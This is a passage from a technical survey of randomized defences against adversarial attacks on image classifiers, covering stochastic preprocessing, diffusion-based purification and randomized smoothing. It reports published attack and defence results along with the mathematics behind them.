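| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
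| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

These mixtures used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time. For ResNet-20, 90% of 45.66% is 41.1%, which is close to the mixture's accuracy under ARC, so the second network seems to have contributed almost nothing under attack. The best policy was never to use it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the second network was not the ideal h₂ and the attacker faced no penalty.

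Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested whether networks protect each other when they have different weak points, using three networks that other researchers had trained for this property. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made against the others. If no change to an input could fool two of them at once, a random choice among the three would be right at least two times in three. Under the ARC attack, it was right only 14.88% of the time. The networks did share weak points, but attacks on one network at a time rarely found them.

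### Standard attacks were often enough

EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws, became the usual attack on random defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether attackers had needed it. They repeated earlier attacks on five published defences with one draw per step, and in some cases used more or smaller steps. The table counts how many gradients each attack computed:

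| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Gradients without | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Switching off random units | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The original attacks had all reached a 100% success rate. The fourth defence isn't random itself, but the original attack on it averaged gradients over random points near the image. PGD doesn't need explicit averaging because each step uses a new random draw, so many small steps average over many draws. Most of these defences therefore hardly slowed an attacker down.

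Averaging gradients over several random draws helps the attacker when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that adds heavy Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and predicts by vote. With a total of 1,000 gradients, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time using ten draws per step and 34.8% using one.

### What happens when a model learns to ignore the randomness

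Strong randomness also makes the model less accurate, so developers usually train it on transformed images. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues) argues that teaching a model to recognise transformed inputs amounts to teaching it to ignore the transformation. If this training worked perfectly, the model would give the same answer whatever the random draw, and an attacker could ignore the defence.

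They make the argument precise with an example in which each input x is a single number. Values for cats are normally distributed with mean +1 and values for dogs with mean −1. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The best classifier predicts "cat" if x is above 0. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to x. Let σ = 1, and let the attacker move x by up to ε = 0.5.

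With the noise, cats are centred on 2 and dogs on 0, and the variance is 1 + σ² = 2. If the classifier keeps its boundary at 0, it gets half the dogs wrong. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is

without an attack: ½ × [Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] = 0.711

under attack: ½ × [Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] = 0.609.

Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centres. If the defence then votes over very many draws, the noise cancels and the answer is "cat" exactly when x is above 0, which is the same rule as the original classifier without any defence.

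| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, not retrained | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Noise, retrained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Retrained, with voting | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

Gao and colleagues call the last column robust accuracy. They prove that, for this example with σ = 1 and ε = 1, it strictly falls as the classifier agrees more often with the undefended one. But robust accuracy in the usual sense, as on RobustBench, is the middle column, and here it rises. The untrained defence does well in the last column because the noise makes it misclassify many inputs near the boundary before any attack. The last column excludes those inputs, and the remaining ones are harder to push across the boundary. Gao and colleagues also attribute the apparent robustness to such errors.

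At the theorem's budget of ε = 1, every version classifies exactly half of all inputs correctly under attack. The last column falls from 0.704 to 0.658 to 0.594 only because accuracy without an attack rises. The theorem shows that learning to ignore the noise removes the defence's apparent benefit, but it doesn't show that the classifier becomes less accurate under attack. At a larger budget of 1.5, however, accuracy under attack (the middle column) also falls, from 0.391 to 0.362 to 0.309. When an attacker can defeat a classifier on more than half of the inputs, adding random errors can raise its accuracy under attack. This applies to undefended image classifiers, because PGD can fool them on almost every image.

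Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. With six of BaRT's transformations, training on transformed images raised clean accuracy on Imagenette above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. On CIFAR-10, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and ran a targeted attack, which succeeded 1.1% of the time before training on noisy images and 29.5% afterwards. But the network's resistance before this training was of no practical use, because its clean accuracy was only 14.7%, compared with 77.9% afterwards.

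Even after training, the attack's success rate fell as the noise grew, from 63.1% at a standard deviation of 0.12 to 12.3% at 1.0. Training on noise seems to give real networks some robustness that the one-dimensional example can't show, although clean accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 56.7%.

### Attackers who have to ask

An attacker without the weights can estimate a slope by sending two queries:

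slope along u ≈ [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

Here f is the model's score for its first choice minus its score for its second, u is a random direction and μ is a small step. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh noise of size ν to every query in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Suppose the true slope is 1 and μ is 0.01. Without noise, the two answers should differ by 0.01. If noise typically shifts each answer by 0.01, it shifts their difference by about 0.014, which is more than the difference the attacker is trying to measure.

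Their analysis shows that the ratio of the noise size to the attacker's step size, ν/μ, matters most. The upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², so noise as large as the attacker's step makes this limit about six times higher than it would be without noise. An upper limit doesn't prove that a better attack would need as many queries.

An attacker can respond by taking larger steps. With ν and μ both at 0.01, one standard attack almost never failed. But larger steps give less accurate slope estimates, and raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 22.8% and 25.7%. The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, but reducing the noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries, which helps the defender when a service charges for queries or limits them. Qin and colleagues also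 found that adding noise to an adversarially trained model improved its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1%.

Even this benefit may not require randomness. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that determined attackers can average out the noise or make more queries. Their defence makes small, non-random changes to the probabilities that the model returns, so that the slopes an attacker estimates point in a misleading direction. It slowed attacks that rely on probabilities, but because it never changes the top label, it would not affect an attacker who uses only the labels.

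### Attackers who try again

An attacker who can keep resubmitting an image can beat a random defence even if it rarely fails. If the defence is right 99% of the time, the chance that it is right on all 100 independent draws is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect the Nag Factor. If the draw is fixed, repeating the query gains nothing. The attacker needs no gradients or probabilities and only has to notice when the label changes.

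Retrying also undermines the game-theoretic argument, because that argument concerns average accuracy. If a mixture uses its weaker network 20% of the time, an attacker who can fool only that network has a 99% chance of reaching it within 20 tries.

Voting over noisy copies of an image makes it harder for an attacker to succeed by resubmitting the image, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a model with two classes is right on 60% of the copies. A vote over 101 copies is then wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker with 100 tries has an 88% chance of success. If the model is right on 80% of the copies, the vote is wrong less than one time in a billion. Voting protects these clear cases, but an attacker can look for changes to the image that make the vote close. Lucas and colleagues tested a smoothing defence on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who simply resubmitted images. Even when it voted over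 100 copies, the random version was less robust than one with fixed noise.

### Fixing the seed

A defence that restarts its random number generator from the same seed before each prediction always draws the same noise. Lucas and colleagues used this to test whether existing defences were robust because their noise was unpredictable. They attacked random and fixed-seed versions with PGD. The two versions of smoothing were about equally robust when the defence voted over five or more noisy copies of the input. Another defence, which adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model (a network that scores how realistic an image looks), was also nearly as robust with a fixed seed.

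DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, lost more accuracy under attack, falling from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with a fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from removing the noise. An attacker who knows there are only two patterns can prepare for both, so the jump from 67% to 83% also suggests that changing the noise made the attack less effective.

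*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives theoretical support for fixing the random draws in advance. It proves that a vote over such draws can keep robustness close to that of the random classifier. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 17^3,072 variants at 8/255, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 8,700.

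Fixing the seed has disadvantages too. The proof of stability for smoothing no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise, although Lucas and colleagues found in their tests that this knowledge hardly helped the attacker. A fixed seed also removes most of the protection against query attacks, because the same noise enters both queries and largely cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Voting with fresh noise also weakens this protection because, as Qin and colleagues point out, it gives the attacker more accurate answers.

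A service could instead derive the noise from the image, so that identical images always get the same answer and different images get different noise. But an attacker could then get new noise by changing a single colour value by 1/255, so retrying would work again.

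## Can a generative model clean an adversarial input?

Cropping or shifting an image leaves most of the attacker's changes in it. Purification tries to remove them with a generative model before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for.

Early methods for cleaning adversarial inputs with a generative model failed badly. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists two that kept only 9% and 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The paper's own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model and did far better at first.

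### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images. During training, a schedule of typically 1,000 steps adds a little Gaussian noise at a time until nothing of the image remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. Running it from pure noise produces a new image. DiffPure starts part of the way along instead:

1. Add the noise of the first t steps to the input (100 steps for the main CIFAR-10 test).
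2. Run the denoising network back through those t steps. Each step also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

The noisy image is √a · x + √(1 − a) · z, where x is the input, z is Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. After 100 steps of a standard schedule, a is about 0.90. For colour values between 0 and 1, this amounts to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17, more than five times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

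Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as the noise grows. Too little noise therefore leaves the attack in place, but the theorem doesn't determine how much is enough. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 in any one direction. If purification works at 100 steps, the denoising network must be removing much of the attack.

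Too much noise destroys the image. The network then has to fill in the missing content, and may turn a cat into a convincing dog. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with a photograph of a panda. As the noise increased, the diffusion model behind DiffPure first lost details such as a bamboo stick, and at four times that noise level the panda was no longer recognisable. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily with more noise, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best setting was between 75 and 150 steps, depending on the attack.

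### How 70.64% became 46.84%

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images against AutoAttack, using EOT with 20 draws and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 89.02% without an attack and 70.64% under attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design and without extra data had 65.24% accuracy under attack.

A gradient-based attack on DiffPure has to backpropagate through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same amount of memory however many steps there are. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

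One of their experiments gave a reason for suspicion. When they replaced the random denoising steps with a deterministic version, clean accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy under the same attack fell to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the model, but it could equally mean that randomness had interfered with the attack.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem differently, by storing only the image at each step and recomputing the rest when the gradient reaches that step. It also added a loss at intermediate steps, which pushes the partly denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising process. This gives the attacker a useful signal without relying on a gradient that has passed through thousands of layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffAttack lowered the accuracy of diffusion-based defences by over 20 points more than earlier attacks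 did, and on ImageNet at 4/255 by over 10 points more.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, separated the effect of the gradients from that of the attack. They imitated the denoising process with fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary gradients fitted in memory. The complete defence still processed the finished adversarial images. These are the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

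| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as first reported | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened denoising | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened denoising | 46.84% |

The large fall needed both PGD and better gradients. PGD did no better than AutoAttack while it relied on the adjoint method, and better gradients alone lowered accuracy under AutoAttack only to 63.60%. The 46.84% figure comes from a shortened process that only approximates the full gradients, so exact gradients might lower it further, though later papers often describe it as the full-gradient result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) cites a similar figure of 45.83% from another group.

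DiffPure no longer had the lead, because an adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Combining the two defences did not help either, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had reported. Lee and Kim put a diffusion model in front of a larger adversarially trained network that had 69.03% accuracy under PGD. With 100 steps of noise, accuracy under PGD with EOT was 58.24%, so purification had made the classifier less robust.

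### When the attacker knows the noise

A further test gives the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence will use. Yuezhang and Wei report that another group lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.8% this way. In Yuezhang and Wei's own version, with 100 steps of noise and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with fresh noise, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% under PGD with known noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, known noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. These drops are much larger than the one Lucas and colleagues found when they fixed DiffPure's seed.

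Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT doesn't remove the masking caused by randomness, because it looks for a change that works against the average of many draws, while the defence classifies the image with a single draw. They compared attack directions using a correlation where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correlation was only 0.08 between attacks prepared for two different draws, and 0.17 between EOT's attack and the one prepared for the actual draw. They therefore count as real robustness only the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise.

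That seems too strict for a service that draws fresh noise for every image. Its attacker must choose one change before the draw, while an attacker who knows the noise can choose a different change for each draw. Knowing the noise can therefore only help, even for a perfect attacker. Yuezhang and Wei's own results show how much this matters, since accuracy was still 77.4% when images prepared for one known draw were tested on another. The rules of Carlini and colleagues also let a defence keep its fresh draws secret.

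So 16.8% is a fair estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy if the seed is fixed or leaks, but not in normal use. It also shows that little of the protection comes from cleaning the image. For fresh noise, 46.84% is still an upper estimate, and nobody has established where between the two figures the true accuracy lies.

### What the cleaning really does

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals. The average L2 distance from the originals was 1.08 after a PGD attack at 8/255 and 3.64 after purification. The largest change to any one value rose from 0.031 to 0.316, and a standard measure of visible similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. These results contradict the obvious explanation of purification, that it brings an attacked image back towards the original, and Nie and colleagues' statement that their purified images match the clean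 ones.

Most of this movement comes from the noise the defence adds. When the noise varies, purified copies of a single clean image end up about 3.28 from their common centre. When the noise is fixed and the input varies slightly, a cloud of inputs with a radius of 1.00 shrinks to a radius of 0.24. Purification with the same noise therefore moves a clean image and its attacked version away from where they started, but leaves them close to each other.

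Yuezhang and Wei measure this with a compression rate:

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Here f is the purifier with its noise fixed and η is a small random change to the image x. A rate of 0.231 means that the change comes out at 23.1% of its original length. The classifier then faces something like an attack with a budget of 1.8/255 instead of 8/255. More steps compress more, and robustness rises with them:

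| Steps of noise | Compression rate | Accuracy under PGD, known noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The relationship between compression and robustness is close enough to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a change the classifier alone could withstand on each image, then calculated how many images would still be classified correctly if the attack were shrunk by the compression rate. For the 100-step purifier, they predicted 26.0% and measured 23.7%. For a sampler with deterministic denoising, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. A version that runs only the denoising steps compressed more strongly than either and had a measured robustness of 34.9%, below the predicted 40.9%. This result is evidence against the idea that purification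 works by masking the attack with noise.

A simplified model explains where the compression comes from. Suppose natural images follow a Gaussian distribution, and a denoising step of size h moves each image towards more probable ones. Along a direction in which natural images have variance σ², the step multiplies any change by

1 − h/σ².

With h = 0.005, ten steps leave 95% of a change where images vary a lot (σ² = 1), but only 0.1% where they hardly vary (σ² = 0.01), because each step there halves the change. Yuezhang and Wei found the same tendency in real diffusion models, where the denoiser removes changes that don't look like natural variation and largely preserves those that do.

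The compression rate describes random changes, most of which look nothing like natural variation. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a change that resembles natural variation.

### Attacks that look like ordinary variation

Kassis and colleagues (2025) exploited this kind of weakness with an attack called DiffBreak. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes the attack as making low-frequency changes, such as gradual shifts in brightness or colour across the picture, instead of fine speckle. DiffBreak has no L∞ or L2 budget. It keeps the altered picture looking similar to the original by using a perceptual measure, which compares the features a neural network extracts from each image.

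Wesego and Rooshenas ran DiffBreak on CIFAR-10 for 100 steps with 20 random draws. A version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in a single step both had 0.0% accuracy. Each of the three trials used only 64 images, but the sample size hardly matters because no image was classified correctly.

This 0.0% doesn't replace the 46.84%, because DiffBreak may make changes that an L∞ budget of 8/255 forbids, but it does weaken the claim that purification protects against every kind of attack. Nie and colleagues had supported that claim by testing three attacks on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's accuracy was 70.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 70.9% at an L2 budget of 1, and 55.0% against spatial distortions with a limit of 0.05. A network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. But the tests of DiffPure used the adjoint method, so its lead is probably exaggerated.

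### More noise, held in place: NADD

Some newer purifiers try to use more noise without losing the image by pulling the denoising process towards the input, but the input may contain the attack. Lee and Kim tested one such purifier, GDMP, on CIFAR-10 with PGD and EOT at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack fell from 38.44% without the pull to 24.06% with it, and to 6.88% when the pull used a measure of visual similarity, because the pull was putting the attack back.

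In NADD, Nguyen and colleagues guide the image towards a random target near the input instead of towards the input itself. The target's distance from the input lies between a minimum and a maximum, so the possible targets form a ring. They guide the image early in the denoising and stop before the end. When they continued to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero. Their diffusion model also needs fewer than 40 steps, so the attacker can compute gradients through the whole defence. Purifying an ImageNet picture takes 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure.

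On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, NADD's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with EOT. The lower figure is the better estimate of its robustness, and it is well above DiffPure's 46.84% but below the adversarially trained network's 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD's accuracy was 44.23% under AutoAttack, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record. It is the highest among the networks they compared, but the 30 adversarially robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey, some of them much larger, average 46.7% at the same budget.

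Nguyen and colleagues say that NADD doesn't rely on masked gradients. But they also conjecture that the added noise helps by deceiving attackers who depend on estimates from the diffusion model, which sounds much like masking. A test in which the attacker knows the noise would show how much of the gain comes from better cleaning. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's noise and correction steps to future work.

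### Purifying by optimisation: TARO

TARO doesn't run the denoising process once from start to finish. It adjusts the image repeatedly, each time comparing what the diffusion model makes of it at different noise levels. A heavily noised copy gives a coarse reconstruction u_c, which has lost much of the attack and also much of the detail. A lightly noised copy gives a finer reconstruction u_f, which keeps more of both. TARO moves the image towards

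u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

where γ sets how much detail to restore. In a test of several values on CIFAR-10, with PGD and EOT at an L∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 73.56% at γ = 0.5, 87.04% at 1.5 and 55.79% at 3.

The main result at that budget is 88.27%, far above any adversarially trained network, but the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier to save computation. DiffPure's history is one reason to distrust such a number, and Wesego and Rooshenas's own test of CLIPure, an earlier purifier that also works by optimisation, is another. CLIPure's reported accuracy was 91.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas found that the software had been treating the purifier's internal gradients as constants, so the attacker couldn't see how a change to the input would alter the cleaning. Once they corrected this, accuracy was 0.0%.

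They also ran AutoAttack with EOT through TARO's whole optimisation, on 128 CIFAR-10 images. The basic version classified 71.09% correctly. A version with an additional network, trained to recognise adversarial changes, reached 87.50%, and 90.10% under DiffBreak on the small samples of 64 images. Training the additional network requires choosing attacks, which removes part of purification's original appeal. AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points compared with PGD, even with the same gradients. TARO's high figures therefore deserve the same caution that DiffPure's 70.64% needed in 2022, until someone runs PGD with EOT through the whole of TARO.

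## What does randomised smoothing guarantee?

Unlike purification, randomised smoothing comes with a proof of robustness against every attack, known or unknown, that changes the image by no more than a certain L2 length. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the version that most later work uses. The proof applies to any classifier, even if the attacker knows all the weights, but the method requires running the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image.

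### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The theorem states that g gives the same answer for every changed image x + δ whose change δ has an L2 length below

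R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. R is the certified radius.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The attacker can change a single colour value by 64% of its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.9/255 each, and the smoothed classifier will still output "cat".

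The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of 27.7, more than 40 times the radius. But it spreads over 3,072 directions, and its typical size in the direction the attacker chooses is only 0.5.

A larger σ gives a larger radius if the vote stays the same, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got their best result at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, which gave a clean accuracy of 67%. Their best result at a radius of 3.0 needed σ = 1.0, which lowered clean accuracy to 44%.

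### The worst possible classifier

Suppose there are two classes, and we know only that the base classifier f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x as "cat". The attacker's change δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The proof identifies the worst case, which is the classifier with the same p_A that labels the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ as "cat".

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around x. The worst classifier answers "cat" on a region that contains a share p_A of this cloud and as little as possible of the cloud shifted by δ. This region is made up of the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original one, which are those furthest in the direction opposite to δ. The region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The reasoning is the same as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result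 about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. After the shift, the share of "cat" answers is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and this is the same radius as before. In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the copies labelled "cat", and a change of 0.64 could bring the share down to 50%. Since no other classifier with the same p_A does worse than the half-space, the guarantee holds for all of them.

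The half-space also proves that the radius can't be increased without knowing more about f. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave smaller radii for the same vote.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. In the earlier example, the 3,072 weights have a Euclidean length of 0.554 and the cat image has a score of 0.5, so its L2 distance from the boundary is 0.5/0.554 = 0.90. Smoothing doesn't change this classifier's answers, and the formula gives the same radius of 0.90 for any σ. A deep network is not linear, so its smoothed version may resist larger changes than the formula can certify.

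### Certifying by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count, with an error rate of 0.001, and set p_B to one minus this bound.
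4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If the network labels 90,000 of the copies "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63 instead of the ideal 0.64. If it labelled 90 out of only 100 copies "cat", the bound would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38.

Certifying a large radius takes many samples, even when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. A million copies raise the radius only to about 4.3σ. A classifier that always answers "cat" is stable at any distance, but sampling can certify this only up to a finite radius.

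The process took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one card (*RRISE*, 2026).

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. The system classifies perhaps 100 copies and returns the most common label if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains. If the copies receive only two different labels and the error rate is set at 0.001, the most common label needs at least 67 of 100 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

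### What the certificate leaves out

A stable prediction can still be wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a smoothed ImageNet network had a certified radius of at least 0.14 on 70.1% of images, but its answer was both certified and correct on only 56.1%, so one in five certified answers was wrong. The usual measure, certified accuracy, counts only the images where the answer is both certified and correct.

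The proof also concerns the ideal vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system takes a finite sample, and the difference matters a great deal near the edge of the radius. In the cat example, a change of length 0.6 is inside the radius of 0.64, so the ideal vote is still "cat", but the share of "cat" answers may be as low as 53%. At 53%, a simple majority vote over 101 copies would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and an attacker who can resubmit the image would soon get the wrong answer. The more careful rule, which requires 67 votes out of 100, would abstain more than 99% of the time. That prevents most errors, but it lets the attacker disable the classifier without leaving the certified region.

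A developer can avoid the problem by guaranteeing the prediction over a smaller distance. Within a distance of 0.30, the network still classifies at least 75% of the noisy copies as "cat", so even a vote over 101 copies is almost never wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest a variant of the theorem that certifies a margin of this kind.

Sampling adds a small risk that a certified radius is too large. An error rate of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten on average could have this error.

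Like other norm budgets, the certified radius is usually far too small to cover a rotation or a patch. The certificate also guarantees only the predicted label, so an explanation of the prediction may change within the radius unless it is separately certified.

The guarantee still applies if someone altered the image before the system received it, provided the change is smaller than the radius. The system computes the radius around the received image, but because distance is symmetric, the original also lies within that radius. For example, if the received image has a radius of 0.64 and the original is less than 0.64 away, both get the same label.

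### Why L∞ guarantees are weak

A change of at most ε to each of d colour values has an L2 length of at most ε√d, so dividing the L2 radius by √d gives an L∞ guarantee. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, and the radius of 0.64 becomes 2.9/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same radius becomes about 0.4/255. An ordinary digital image stores colours in whole steps of 1/255, so a guarantee of 0.4/255 covers no change that an attacker could save in such a file.

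The conversion sometimes loses nothing. For the linear classifier above, it gives 0.90/55.4 = 4.2/255, which is the smallest L∞ perturbation that changes the prediction from cat to dog.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other noise distributions would suit other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) identifies the best noise shapes for a given set of permitted changes, at least for images on which the vote is close. For example, when the limit is on the sum of the absolute sizes of all the changes (the L1 norm), the best noise has a density whose level sets are cubes.

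For L∞, changing the noise helps little. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent for each colour value, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. They proved that the L∞ radius can be no more than

σ/(2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, this limit is 5.1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7/255 for the larger image. Gaussian noise reaches more than half of it. Some obvious alternatives are far worse. For example, uniform noise with the same standard deviation can't certify more than 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10, whatever the vote.

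The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the colour values. As in the linear example, the noise partly cancels while the attacker's changes accumulate, so the noise typically moves the sum by σ√d and the attack moves it by εd. The attacker can therefore overcome the noise by changing each value by roughly σ/√d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including those with correlated noise across pixels. It shows that noise that protects every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to the input dimension d for at least 99% of the colour values. It concludes that using Gaussian smoothing and dividing the certified radius by √d is almost optimal.

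The "almost" here covers a large constant factor. Suppose we want an L∞ guarantee of 8/255 for the 224 by 224 image when the vote is 90% to 10%. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 9.5, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, and nothing of the picture would remain. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, any noise that is independent across pixels would need at least 5.4, which would also destroy the picture. The general bound of Blum and colleagues requires only about 0.24, a level at which networks still recognise most images. Noise that is correlated across pixels could therefore do much better in principle, although Blum and colleagues argue that the amount needed would still grow with dimension.

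High resolution is also less of a problem than these formulas suggest. Cohen and colleagues observed that a large version of a photograph tolerates more noise than a small one. If a network averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels, the noise shrinks fourfold while most of the picture's content survives. The large version has 16 times as many values, so it needs four times as much noise for the same L∞ guarantee, but the averaging offsets this increase. Higher resolution therefore does not make the guarantee harder to obtain, but even at 56 by 56 pixels, a guarantee of 8/255 would need a standard deviation of 2.4.

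### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but an ordinary network misclassifies most heavily noisy images, so the theorem gives it only short radii or none. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the network on images with noise of the same σ. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training, attacking the smoothed classifier instead of the base network.

A third approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as f. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used publicly available diffusion models as the denoiser. To match the model's noise to σ, they chose the step at which (1 − a)/a equals σ², with a defined as in DiffPure's noise formula, and scaled the noisy image by √a. Unlike DiffPure's robustness, the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on whether an attacker can find good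 gradients.

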